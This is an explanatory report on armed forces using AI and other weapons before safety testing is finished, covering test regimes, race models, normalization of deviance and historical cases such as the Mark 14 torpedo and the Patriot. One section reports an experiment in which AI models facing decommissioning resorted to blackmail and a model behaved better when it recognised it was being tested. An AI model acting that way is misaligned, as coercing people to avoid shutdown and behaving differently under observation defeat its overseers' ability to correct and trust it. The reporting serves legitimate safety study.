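# Wartime Use of AI Before Safety Testing Is Complete

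## What is normally tested before a military or general-purpose AI system is used?

Armed forces at war often start using artificial intelligence before finishing the tests that peacetime rules require, and sometimes without doing those tests at all. The systems include drones that steer themselves over the last stretch to a target, software that proposes targets to officers, and general-purpose language models like those the public uses for writing and programming. Supporters of fast fielding (giving a system to military units for real use) argue that people also die when a weapon arrives late. Critics reply that soldiers and civilians are harmed by faults that a safety evaluation would have found. Both arguments depend on what faults can be found by such an evaluation, which is a structured check, before use, of how a system fails, how often, and with what harm.

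Testing practice can vary widely, as two American aircraft show. In early 2024 the Pentagon's independent test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), signed its report on the F-35 fighter after several years of testing. According to DOT&E's *2024 Annual Report*, the results went to defence leaders and Congress and informed the decision to start full-rate production in a $2 trillion programme. LUCAS, a one-way attack drone modelled on Iran's Shahed, costs about $35,000. The Pentagon first showed it publicly in July 2025, and US forces used it against Iran in February 2026. The gap was seven months according to the U.S. Army's *Indiana Guard innovation accelerates timeline for combat attack system*, and eight months according to Deccan Herald's *US debuts suicide drone in Iran after fast tracked Pentagon procurement*, a Reuters story, compared with the years that development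 usually takes.

Less than three months before that first strike, *Low-cost combat attack system tested at U.S. Army Yuma Proving Ground* (Schauer, 2025) described evaluators flying LUCAS with inert payloads in trials for the Marine Corps. The intended warhead did not yet exist, and safety certification tests were still to come. Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, had already deployed the drone there, according to The War Zone's *American-Made Shahed-136 Kamikaze Drone Clones Being Tested By Marines*. Its version may have gone through other, unpublished tests.

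Military systems can be used in combat before their operational testing is complete. Marine F-35s struck targets in Afghanistan in September 2018, before the aircraft's formal operational test had begun. The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) bars a major programme from going beyond low-rate production until DOT&E has reported to the Secretary of Defense and Congress. That rule limits how many systems the Pentagon buys, but it does not stop a commander from using the ones already delivered.

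### The normal sequence for a weapon

The developer's engineers first check parts, software and then the assembled system against the contract, which should expose broken components and bugs. The government then runs developmental tests while a redesign is still affordable. Both stages include verification, which checks whether the system was built to its specification, and validation, which checks whether a system built that way does the job. For example, a target detector could pass verification by meeting a required accuracy on daylight images but fail validation because the unit that needs it fights at night.

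In operational testing, a system's ordinary users operate the finished version under realistic conditions. Under the Department of Defense instruction, trained operators must use equipment representative of what units will receive, in extreme environments and against the threats they can expect, including cyberattack and jamming. A test agency within the armed services runs the trial. For programmes on its oversight list, DOT&E then analyses the data separately, so the people who built or bought the system are not the final judges of whether it works. Live-fire tests, which are a separate requirement, examine whether the system survives attack and does the damage it should.

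This stage catches problems that a specification check can miss. FlightGlobal reported that a new jamming pod for Navy aircraft performed as well as its predecessor on the test ranges, and in some cases better, but DOT&E judged it unsuitable for operational missions, mainly because it was unreliable. In the same round of reports, an anti-radar missile succeeded in only one of three tests against simulated air defences.

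The normal sequence has faults. Even on an ordinary peacetime schedule, the Navy plans to declare that missile ready for initial use before its formal operational test. Range safety, secrecy and cost also restrict live trials, as DOT&E acknowledges, so testers rely on simulations that themselves need validation. Some of the impatience with normal testing is therefore fair, but GAO, the auditing arm of the US Congress, recommends earlier and more frequent testing. It has urged the Pentagon to bring testers into acquisition planning, test in repeated rounds and take continual input from users.

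Lawyers review new weapons separately. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires member states to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon, means or method of warfare in some or all circumstances. The United States and Israel never joined the protocol, but US policy requires legal reviews. Reviewers can identify a weapon that cannot be aimed at a military target, or one whose injuries serve no military purpose. Article 36 does not prescribe a test method or require states to publish the result.

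Lawyers who review military AI systems depend heavily on test results. Callahan (2025), in *The Practical Role of 'Test and Evaluation' in Military AI*, describes a surveillance system watching a convoy of identical pickup trucks, a type that both civilians and irregular fighters drive. The law requires distinguishing civilians from combatants, and design documents can't show whether the software can do this, so testers have to run it on thousands of ambiguous scenes. Proportionality, the rule against civilian harm that is excessive for the military gain, is even harder to test because no accuracy score captures it. Callahan proposes simulated strikes in which testers see whether a planning model offers a smaller munition or advises against the attack. He works for Scale AI, which develops AI tests with the Pentagon, so he has an interest in this conclusion, but it is hard to dispute that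 legal review depends on test data.

### Why AI is harder to test

An engineer can trace a fault in conventional software through rules that a programmer wrote, but modern AI models have no such rules. Training adjusts huge numbers of numerical parameters until the outputs fit the examples, and two training runs on the same data can produce different models. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to reach a coin that always lay at the far right of an obstacle course. The agent scored perfectly in training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the right-hand edge. It had learned to go right rather than to reach the coin, and no test with the coin in its usual place could have revealed this.

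The Pentagon's main defence against this is to withhold some test data from developers. Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational tests of AI, developers get one set of data for training, another for tuning, and a test set that they share with the testers. The testers also keep an independent set that developers never see, so developers cannot tune a model to it, knowingly or not. This set has no items in common with the others and includes conditions that the training data lacked.

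Even a fair exam can mislead if the battlefield has a different mix of objects. Two of the manual's measures make this plain. Recall is the share of real targets that the software finds. Precision is the share of its alerts that are correct:

precision = true alerts ÷ (true alerts + false alerts)

Suppose a detector flags 90% of military trucks and wrongly flags 2% of civilian ones. On a test set of 500 military and 500 civilian trucks, it raises 450 true alerts and 10 false ones, for a precision of about 98%. In a region with 100 military trucks and 9,900 civilian ones, the same detector raises 90 true alerts and 198 false ones, and its precision drops to about 31%. Its recall is still 90%, but more than two-thirds of its alerts are now for civilian trucks. This assumes that the error rates stay the same in the field, but camouflage, smoke or an unfamiliar model of truck would change them.

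A test result applies to one version of a model and may not hold after an update. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, argue that generative models, which produce text or plans and change constantly, have made it obsolete to test once and deploy indefinitely. Even a model that isn't updated can perform worse as real-world conditions diverge from its training data, which engineers call drift. *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV* (test, evaluation, verification and validation) proposes a new round of tests before every move to a different operational environment. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* finds no established consensus on how often to retest between such moves.

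Tests also cover the operators, because a person who checks the system's proposals is a safeguard only if they can tell good proposals from bad ones at the speed of the real job. Laboratory tests of the model alone don't measure this. Kane and Chaudhry worry that operators will defer too much to fluent recommendations with precise coordinates. By contrast, according to the Federation of American Scientists memo, expert test pilots in a US programme on AI fighter pilots often overrode the software too early because they distrusted its unfamiliar tactics. The Department of Defense manual therefore has testers measure whether users can predict the system's actions and react when it misbehaves. The department's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) moves "calibrated trust", or trust that matches actual reliability, into the earlier developmental tests.

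### What frontier developers test before release

The companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, instead test for dangerous capabilities, misuse and misaligned behaviour. Dangerous capabilities are those such as giving useful help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. Tests for misuse mainly check whether a user can get the model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. Misaligned behaviour is when a model pursues something other than what its makers intended.

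CNAS describes one experiment that is an example of the last group. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, placed leading models in a simulated company with access to its email. In one scenario the model could discover that it faced decommissioning and that an executive was having an affair. Models from several developers regularly used blackmail. Critics called the set-up unrealistic, and Anthropic's researchers conceded that real deployments would rarely combine so many cues. In some of these evaluations Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, showed signs of recognising that it might be in a test more than 80% of the time, compared with under 10% for its predecessor. When Anthropic suppressed the internal features linked to that recognition, the model misbehaved more. A model may therefore behave well partly because it is being tested.

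Even if the result is sound, it shows little about how well the model chooses targets, because nobody asked the model to choose any. A refusal test, for example, gives no error rate for telling an ammunition truck from a water truck. CNAS points out that military work can call for secrecy, deception and the use of force, which conflicts with developers' aim of making models helpful, honest and harmless. Public benchmarks do not fill the gap. *The Pentagon's AI Problem Isn't Algorithms, It's Evaluation*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), counted 8,208 benchmark studies of language models in 2025 and found that only about 2% concerned defence, mostly cyberattacks and biosecurity. When Scale AI and CSIS did test models on foreign-policy crises, Callahan reports, the models recommended escalation more readily for the United States or Britain than for China, Russia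 or India, a difference that general release tests would not normally look for.

### Four ways to skip a test

"Untested" covers several different situations, and they leave different evidence behind.

A system may be exempt, meaning the rule never applied to it. The Pentagon's AI test manual, as issued in December 2024, excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning (training by reward) until test procedures for them mature. If a developer did not test its language model for targeting, and the military uses the model to rank targets, the manual does not cover that use either. The EU's AI Act is aimed at civilian uses. An exemption is the easiest of the four to overlook because no official has to sign anything for a particular system.

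A test is waived when the rules require it but an official decides that it need not be done in a particular case. There should at least be a record of who made the decision and why. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the Pentagon set up a board in January 2026 that can waive testing requirements not set by statute.

A shortened test is one run in less time or under fewer conditions, or with part of the work postponed until after fielding. The US pathway for urgent needs, meant for equipment that can reach units in under two years, allows an assessment after deployment. The Pentagon's 30-day target for adopting new frontier models also leaves less time for evaluation before use. Shortening a test can be reasonable if testers drop the least informative trials and keep those that look for dangerous failures. But readers can't tell from the word "shortened" alone which trials were dropped, and a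 postponed test may never happen.

Finally, officials may count field use as the test. In June 2025 the US Air Force dropped 14 GBU-57 bunker-busting bombs on Iranian nuclear sites, the first publicly reported use of the weapon in combat. DOT&E found that the bombs had guided accurately and functioned as intended, and removed the weapon from its oversight list, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Testing Shows Progress on Key Air Force Missiles and Bombs*. The GBU-57 already had a long test history and is not an AI system. Fourteen successful drops are decent evidence about a bomb's guidance and fuze, but they would be much weaker evidence about a target detector, because its errors depend on what is in front of the camera.

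Several of these can apply to one system at once. For example, an exempt language model could run inside a targeting platform that had a shortened trial. The public record does not show which applies to LUCAS. The December trials suggest a shortened sequence, but without Central Command's test records, outsiders cannot rule out a waiver or a full set of tests done very quickly.

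## Why does war shorten testing?

In peacetime, a late weapon mostly costs money. In war, people may die in every month that a useful system spends in trials, so commanders have a reason to use it early. A simple comparison shows what they are trading. Immediate use is better than a full test if

months of delay × loss per month > chance of a serious fault × harm from it

The left side is the cost of waiting. The right side is the average cost of using a system that may be faulty.

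In an example with invented numbers, an army has new software that finds enemy rocket launchers, and each month without it leads to 50 more deaths. A full test would take six months. There is a 0.2 chance that the software has a fault that would kill 1,000 people, and the full test would catch it. Waiting for the test would lead to 6 × 50 = 300 deaths. Immediate use would lead to 0.2 × 1,000 = 200 deaths on average, 100 fewer than waiting.

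A short test leads to fewer deaths than either alternative. Suppose one month of trials would find half of the faults. The army loses 50 lives to the delay, and the chance of an undiscovered fault drops to 0.1. That remaining risk adds 100 deaths on average, for a total of 150.

Now suppose that the army had counted only deaths on its own side, and that the fault would also kill 1,000 foreign civilians. Counting them doubles the harm:

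| Option | Own side only | Foreign civilians included |
|---|---|---|
| Full six-month test | 300 | 300 |
| One-month test | 50 + 100 = 150 | 50 + 200 = 250 |
| Immediate use | 200 | 400 |

Full testing now beats immediate use, but the one-month test is still the best of the three. Full testing would be better than the one-month test only if the fault would kill more than 2,500 people. The software is the same in both columns, and the ranking changed because the army counted more of the deaths.

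Supporters of fast fielding can also count foreign civilian deaths. If the army's existing weapons are less accurate, foreign civilians also die while the replacement is being tested. At 50 such deaths a month, the full test leads to 600 deaths and immediate use to 400, so immediate use is again the less deadly option. A fair comparison has to include foreign civilian deaths under both options.

The people who decide whether to shorten testing usually belong to the side that suffers from the delay, and the foreign civilians whom a fault might kill have no say. The law of war requires commanders to weigh those civilians' lives but doesn't specify how much weight to give them. American surveys suggest that voters would give them less weight than American lives. In a survey experiment about a fictional US operation in Afghanistan, *Weighing Lives in War* found Americans significantly more willing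 to accept the deaths of foreign civilians than of American ones. OpenGlobalRights' *Use of force* reported that 44% preferred a strike that would kill 180 more Afghan civilians even when military leaders had concluded that it would have little effect on the war. Still, *Not Just a War Theory* found that most Americans would risk some soldiers' deaths to spare more foreign civilians, although the same respondents leaned heavily towards protecting the soldiers. These are opinions about air strikes, and officers may weigh lives differently when they approve software.

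The accident rate of 0.2 is the hardest number to obtain. Scharre (2021) notes in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* that accident rates are unknown for technology still in development, which is why people test it. An army that skips testing therefore has to guess the accident rate, which it needs to judge whether skipping was wise.

### What pushes armies towards shorter tests

A long test is less useful when the enemy adapts within weeks, as in Ukraine's drone war. By the end of a six-month trial, the jamming or camouflage that testers imitated may be out of date, and the system may have lost much of its advantage. In its *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, the Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department now calls itself, wants feedback from operators within days and updates "faster than the enemy can adapt". But each update makes earlier test results less reliable, so a fast-moving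 enemy is a good reason to run short, repeated tests rather than skip testing.

Haste also leaves operators less time to rehearse. In *AI on the Frontline*, Kreps (2025) cites the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 civilians. Investigators concluded that the ship's Aegis combat system had performed as designed. The operators had misread ambiguous signals under stress. Kreps links this failure to poor preparation for degraded conditions.

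Militaries keep a weapon's faults secret because publishing them would help the enemy. Secrecy also limits how many people can look for those faults, and it leaves each side guessing about the other's progress. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) describes how the US Air Force believed in 1957 that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and would have hundreds as early as 1959. The United States rushed its own programme, and when it learned of the mistake in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

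Funding can reward speed directly. The Department of War ranks AI projects by "speed and impact", requires monthly progress reports from their leaders, and bases future funding mainly on how much people use a system and on its effect on missions. The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* reports that GenAI.mil, the department's generative AI platform, grew from 80,000 daily users at its launch in December 2025 to 1.5 million in June 2026. That growth shows that staff find the tools handy or feel pressure to use them, but not how often the answers are wrong. A measure of mission effect could include errors if somebody records them.

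Budget pressure can shorten tests even without a war. Developers of the V-22 Osprey, which tilts its rotors to take off like a helicopter, planned 103 tests of a dangerous airflow condition called vortex ring state but carried out 33 because of schedule pressure. In April 2000, that condition caused a crash that killed 19 service members. Scharre quotes the programme manager as admitting that a funding deadline had mattered more than doing all the testing they could.

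Soldiers also adopt tools that nobody has approved. Kreps sorts the ways in which AI enters military use into four kinds, and they differ in who could have insisted on a test:

- In top-down adoption, senior officials sponsor and fund a programme. Project Maven, which began as software to detect objects in video, went from training its algorithms to live use in under a year. An official can order a test here, and can later be asked why there wasn't one.
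- In exercise-driven adoption, units try out tools during drills. Allied forces did this with ConductorOS, which combines sensor data, during the Talisman Sabre exercise in 2025. Operators get real practice, but an exercise may lack the jamming and confusion of combat.
- In unofficial or "shadow" adoption, a unit picks up a commercial or open-source tool by itself. There is no waiver because nobody has asked for permission.
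- In-theatre updates are official, but developers change the system while units are fighting with it. Ukraine's Delta, which combines drone, satellite and sensor data, received updates within days, which leaves little time to test each one.

Soldiers usually start using a tool unofficially because it solves an immediate problem. American soldiers bought commercial GPS receivers in the 1990s and found them useful in the field. Ukrainian soldiers coordinated through WhatsApp and Telegram, but the apps leaked metadata. In September 2024, Ukraine banned Telegram on state-issued devices, warning that Russian forces could use it to track movements and calibrate missile strikes. Banning such tools without a safe substitute would leave soldiers with the problem the tools had solved, so Kreps recommends that commanders supply approved alternatives.

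Finally, losses from delay can be easier to see than losses from faults. An army knows how many soldiers it lost last month, and its commanders can name the equipment that might have saved them. The harm from a fault is hypothetical until the system is fielded, and may be hard to trace afterwards. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that officers under time pressure struggle to verify a machine's recommendations independently. If the software also keeps no reliable log, investigators may never learn why it proposed the wrong building, and the strike may remain recorded as a success.

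This imbalance is weaker when faults kill the military's own people, as in the V-22 crashes, which led to public investigations. Even so, armed forces get used to accidents. Scharre reports that accidents caused nearly 32% of US service members' deaths between 2006 and 2020, and that senior officials paid attention mainly when several happened close together.

### What race models predict

The comparison so far has treated the enemy's behavior as fixed. Models of technology races add an opponent who is also deciding how much safety to give up. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known of these models, designed for teams competing to build the first powerful AI.

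Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ. Each chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

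Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so the cut gains it εse/μ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

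s = μ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

In the model, when two teams compete with capability weighted equally with safety (μ = 1) and full enmity (e = 1), each chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the race ends in disaster half the time. With five teams, the risk rises to 80%. If two teams halve their enmity, both choose complete safety. All the teams are rational and none wants a disaster, but each cuts corners because the others can do the same.

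Surprisingly, the race is more dangerous when the teams know how capable they are. If both teams in the example learn their own capability, the risk rises from a half to two-thirds, because a team that knows it is weak has more reason to neglect safety. The risk is also two-thirds if each team learns the other's capability, because a team that is only slightly ahead is afraid to put much effort into safety.

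Emery-Xu and colleagues made the model more realistic by letting luck affect who wins. They found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead nearly guarantees victory. When luck plays a larger part, cutting corners does less to improve the chance of winning, and openness about capabilities can reduce the risk. Whether secrecy is safer therefore depends on the technology.

A third model is closer to a wartime decision, because each state can deploy a technology now or wait until it understands the dangers. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find that a state that is far behind, or only moderately hostile, does not use the technology unless it catches up. A very hostile state that is only slightly behind will use it despite the risk. Making the technology somewhat safer may not help much, since states may respond by using it more boldly.

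One experiment gives some support to the idea that falling behind leads competitors to take more risks. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports a game that 338 participants played in pairs. In each round, a safe choice moved a player one step forward, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps but added to the risk of a setback if they won or tied. Players chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind and after their opponent had chosen it. However, these patterns came from exploratory analysis, and the effects predicted in advance did not appear. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no significant difference, and players' general taste for risk did not predict their choices.

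War fits these models in some ways. Enmity is high, and each side can see the other using new weapons. Enmity may even exceed 1, meaning that a side would prefer a shared disaster to the enemy's victory. Armstrong and colleagues left out this case. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) argues that leaders who are 99% certain of losing a war might accept a 10% chance of human extinction instead. Few decisions about battlefield software involve stakes that high.

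The models' other assumptions fit war badly. They assume that one prize ends the race, but armies at war field many systems and mostly gain small, temporary advantages, so skipping a single test gains an army less. The models also assume that disasters hurt everyone equally. Faulty targeting software could kill foreign civilians and do little harm to the army that uses it, which would make that army more careless than the models predict. The risk that a drone will attack its own operators has the opposite effect, since the army would bear all the harm and the enemy would gain.

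The models also include the delay that safety work causes but not its benefits. Much of a weapon's safety evaluation checks whether it works, and a drone that loses its target is both unsafe and useless. Scharre therefore sees strong institutional reasons for armed forces to want robust systems. Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, similarly argues that competition has rewarded companies that built better tools for making AI models behave as intended. The incentive to fix faults is strongest when users notice them, and weaker for a wrong strike that nobody investigates.

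Even a mistaken belief in an arms race can shorten testing. Scharre argued in 2021 that military AI was not an arms race by the usual definition, since the Pentagon spent about 0.7% of its 2020 budget on AI research. He advised governments to avoid the phrase because it might encourage rivals to take shortcuts. The Department of War used the phrase in its 2026 strategy, where it also wrote that moving slowly is the greater risk.

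### Normalization of deviance

An army can also give up testing gradually, without anyone weighing the harm of delay against the risk of faults. The sociologist Diane Vaughan named this process "normalization of deviance" after studying the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. People in an organisation depart from a safety rule, nothing terrible happens, and after enough repetitions they come to see the departure as normal.

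Rubber seals called O-rings were supposed to keep hot gas inside the space shuttle's booster rockets. Engineers had seen problems with them on earlier flights and tried fixes, including a heat-resistant putty. Because the shuttle kept returning, managers at the space agency NASA came to regard the seals as an acceptable risk, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. The night before the Challenger launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying below 53°F. They did not have enough data to persuade the managers, and the shuttle took off at 36°F. Geraghty's *Normalisation of Deviance (Challenger)* describes how a firm limit was weakened to the statement that lower temperatures were "in the direction of badness".

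Vaughan (1996), in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, found that NASA had followed its own decision procedure and that the people involved believed they were acting responsibly. She had expected to find managers who knowingly broke the rules to keep to a schedule. She blames the way knowledge stayed inside separate groups, which secrecy made worse, and a culture in which staff explained away unwelcome test results. Replacing a few managers would not have fixed these problems. In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after foam struck its wing, and the investigators' findings were similar to those on Challenger.

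A run of safe uses is weaker evidence of safety than people tend to think. A system that fails in 5% of uses has about a 60% chance of getting through ten uses without a failure. NASA could inspect its shuttles for damage when they returned. A one-way attack drone destroys itself, and the people who could report a mistaken target may be dead or on the other side of the front line. Armed forces could therefore drift further from their safety standards than NASA did before anyone noticed.

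To show that this has happened with military AI, an investigator would need a written limit, such as a maximum error rate or a ban on use in cities, and dated records of units later breaking it. The investigator would then check how people treated each breach. It would be strong evidence if the first few breaches needed a signed waiver and later ones needed none, with no new test data to explain the change. It would also be strong evidence if staff began recording faults as normal behaviour, or if the limit became a guideline after several uneventful months. The investigator would also expect the practice to continue after the urgency had passed, for instance during a ceasefire.

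A single waiver, even an unwise one, or an open change of policy would not show drift, because someone made a decision and can answer for it. If commanders renew an exception each time with fresh data and an expiry date, they are doing something closer to weighing the harm of delay against the risk of faults. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that the commercial models inside American targeting software may not have been tested enough for security and reliability. Armed forces seldom publish the waiver records and fault logs needed to tell whether that is drift, a deliberate gamble or a gap in the rules.

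## What happened when earlier wars used technology before testing was finished?

Armed forces publish little about faults in their newest systems, but official historians and investigators have had decades to examine older ones. Their files can show how a fault got past the tests, who noticed it and how long it took to fix. None of the technologies below is AI in the modern sense, though the Patriot missile depended on software that tracked targets automatically.

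### The Mark 14 torpedo

When the United States entered the Second World War in December 1941, its submarines relied on the Mark 14, a torpedo that the Navy had never used in combat. The torpedo ran about 10 feet too deep. Its magnetic exploder, meant to set off the charge beneath a ship's unarmoured keel, often fired early, and its contact exploder, meant for direct hits, often did not fire at all.

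The Navy had skipped realistic tests in peacetime, to save money and keep secrets. Its Bureau of Ordnance sank an old submarine with the magnetic exploder in May 1926 and held no other destructive test of one before the war, according to *Torpedoes*, a chapter of the bureau's own history of the war. The Naval Submarine League's *A New Perspective* describes two shots in the 1926 trials and gives a success rate of 50%. One success in two shots is consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a true success rate from 1% to 99%. The bureau also hid the device from the fleet until the summer of 1941, so the crews who would depend on it had no chance to find its faults. Britain, Germany and Italy already had their own magnetic exploders.

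Testers missed the depth fault for years because the instrument that recorded a torpedo's depth had the same error as the mechanism that controlled it. Both sensed water pressure at badly chosen points on the torpedo. Testers sometimes checked the depth by firing through nets, but when the results differed, they trusted the recorder. For practice shots, crews replaced the warhead with a liquid-filled head, which matched the real one less closely as the bureau made that heavier. They aimed these shots to pass under the target ship, and nobody measured how far under. In 1938 a destroyer command off California saw torpedoes come up with mud on their noses in 90 feet of water, but the bureau's investigator gave more weight to signs of poor maintenance.

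Submarine captains reported misses from the start of the war. In June 1942 Admiral Charles Lockwood ran his own test in Australia, and a torpedo set for 10 feet cut through a net at 25 feet, according to the Council of American Ambassadors' *The Great Torpedo Scandal*. The Navy announced the depth error on 1 August. Correcting it exposed another fault. Torpedoes at the right depth entered a ship's magnetic field sooner and could explode 50 feet short. Submariners believed that about 10% of their shots exploded early, while the Bureau of Ordnance's analysis of combat reports found no more than 2%. On 24 July 1943 Admiral Nimitz ordered his Pacific Fleet submarines and destroyers to disable the magnetic exploder. NavWeaps, a naval reference site, dates the order to June and adds that many captains had already been disabling the exploder once they were out of sight of land.

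On the day of Nimitz's order, the submarine Tinosa fired 15 torpedoes at a large Japanese tanker. The submarine's crew claimed 12 hits, but only the first two salvos produced explosions. Tests then showed that a square hit caused more friction than the firing pin could overcome, which could keep the torpedo from exploding. The Navy fixed the contact exploder in September 1943, 21 months after entering the war.

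Combat records had made the weapon look better than it was. One report from mid-1943 listed only nine contact failures among more than 1,800 torpedoes. An early explosion could look like a hit through a periscope. Submarines claimed 211 sinkings in 1942, but a post-war check of Japanese records cut the number to 109, according to Defense Media Network.

The repaired Mark 14 served for the rest of the war, but sailors still distrusted magnetic exploders thirty years later. The head of the bureau ordered that no torpedo device become standard until it had been tested in conditions as close as possible to battle. The Navy had almost twenty years to test the magnetic exploder, so although the case is often told as a warning against haste, it is better evidence for testing realistically and believing users who report that a weapon doesn't work.

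### DDT

Wartime scientists tested DDT mainly for the use the armed forces had in mind. The Swiss chemist Paul Müller discovered in 1939 that DDT killed insects on contact and stayed active long after application. The Allies needed a way to kill lice, which spread typhus, and older insecticides were scarce. American government laboratories tested DDT on lice and other animals and judged it safe enough to dust on people as a powder. They put off studying its long-term effects on people and wildlife.

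During a typhus outbreak in Naples in the winter of 1943–44, Allied health teams dusted more than a million people with DDT, though they also used other powders at first, and the epidemic soon ended. Waiting several years for long-term studies would have made little sense, since typhus was already killing people and each person received only a few doses.

DDT went on sale to civilians in the United States in 1945. That August, Woodard, Ofner and Montgomery reported in *Science* that DDT built up in the body fat of dogs and passed into their milk. Government wildlife biologists were also warning about harm to birds and fish. Farmers, foresters and households nevertheless spread DDT on a scale that the delousing trials had never examined, and American use reached about 80 million pounds in 1959.

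Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* brought the damage from DDT to wide public attention in 1962, and later research linked a breakdown product of the insecticide to thin eggshells in birds of prey. The US Environmental Protection Agency cancelled nearly all remaining uses in 1972, 27 years after civilian sale began. The Stockholm Convention, a 2001 treaty, still allows DDT against disease-carrying insects, chiefly the mosquitoes that spread malaria.

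The wartime decision to use DDT holds up well. The mistake was to treat evidence about powder on people's clothes as evidence about spray on farmland. American law in 1945 did not require proof of environmental safety before sale, so nobody had to sign a waiver like the ones officials later signed for some medicines given to troops. The mistake also took far longer to correct than the torpedo's faults, because a submarine crew could see a dud within minutes, while the harm from DDT appeared slowly and in places where few of its buyers were looking.

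### The M16 rifle

The US Army gave the M16 little formal testing in 1963 and 1964 because it was buying the rifle only for special purposes. American troops then entered ground combat in Vietnam and asked for more firepower. By 1965 there was too little time for thorough testing, according to the U.S. Army's *Report of the M16 Rifle Review Panel* (1968). The services eventually ran about 250 tests on the rifle, but just two were in tropical conditions, even though it had been used in combat only in the tropics.

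The Army had also changed the gunpowder. The original specification called for a powder made by Du Pont, which said in 1963 that it could not meet the required combination of pressure and bullet speed in mass production. The Army needed 150 million rounds that fiscal year. In the spring of 1964 its engineers tested alternatives but didn't measure how fast the rifle fired with each one. In June the Army approved a "ball" powder with roughly spherical grains.

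The new powder drove the mechanism harder. In later tests, some rifles fired almost 960 rounds a minute, above the design limit of 850. At that speed, the part carrying the bolt could bounce as it closed, and the next round would not fire. A redesigned buffer, which cushions the moving parts, reduced stoppages. In one series of tests, the M16 stopped 11.15 times per 1,000 rounds, while a nearly identical weapon with the new buffer stopped 3.02 times.

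Reports that M-16 rifles were jamming led to hearings in Congress. The House Armed Services Committee's *Report of the Special Subcommittee on the M-16 Rifle Program* (1967) said the Army's failure to correct the ammunition bordered on criminal negligence. Time magazine called the powder the root cause of the problem.

The Army panel's data complicate that account. The hardest jam for soldiers to clear was a spent cartridge stuck in the chamber, and in tests this became less common after the switch to ball powder. The panel linked this jam to pitted chambers, poor maintenance, defective parts and brass of varying hardness. A Marine Corps inspection found about 65% of its rifles unserviceable because of pitting. Cleaning materials were in short supply, and many replacement troops sent to Vietnam between March 1965 and July 1966 had no M16 training programme. The panel belonged to the organisation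 that had approved the powder, so it had a reason to spread the blame, but it also harshly criticised the Army's own tests.

The rifle's manufacturer, Colt's, had recognised the effect of ball powder on the rate of fire by September 1965. New rifles with the better buffer arrived in December 1966, 30 months after the Army approved the powder. The Army had also sent 12 rifles with chrome-plated chambers, which resist corrosion, to Vietnam for evaluation, but in May 1967 a technical team could find only two of them, and nobody had collected any useful data. The Army approved the chrome chamber that month without a test of its own, after a favourable Air Force trial of six rifles. The new chambers arrived in September 1967. Cartridge extraction failures then became less common, so this hurried change helped to repair the damage from earlier ones.

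In June 1967, about half of the riflemen in a congressional survey wanted to exchange their M16s for the older M14. A year later, a panel judged the improved M16 satisfactory with proper maintenance and the right ammunition, but still less reliable than the M14. The M16 and its descendants remained standard American weapons for decades.

### The Patriot at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot air-defence battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to track an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to a rounding error that grew while the system ran.

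The Patriot's designers expected it to defend Europe against aircraft flying at up to about 1,500 miles per hour, and to run for only a few hours before moving. In the Gulf it faced missiles travelling at about 3,750 miles per hour, and crews kept it running for days in one place. The Army tested its endurance under those conditions only after the failure.

After the radar detected a possible Scud, the Patriot's software predicted where the missile would be next and examined only a small region of sky there, called the range gate. If the missile appeared inside, the system kept tracking it. The prediction depended on the missile's speed and the time. The Patriot's clock counted time in tenths of a second, and the software multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds.

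A computer cannot store 0.1 exactly in binary, just as nobody can write one-third exactly as a decimal. The digits run on forever:

0.1 = 0.0001100110011… in binary

The Patriot's 24-bit registers cut off the tail, which left a value too small by about 0.000000095. After 100 hours, the clock had counted

100 × 60 × 60 × 10 = 3,600,000 tenths of a second

so the total error was

3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds

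GAO calculated how far the range gate would move:

| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
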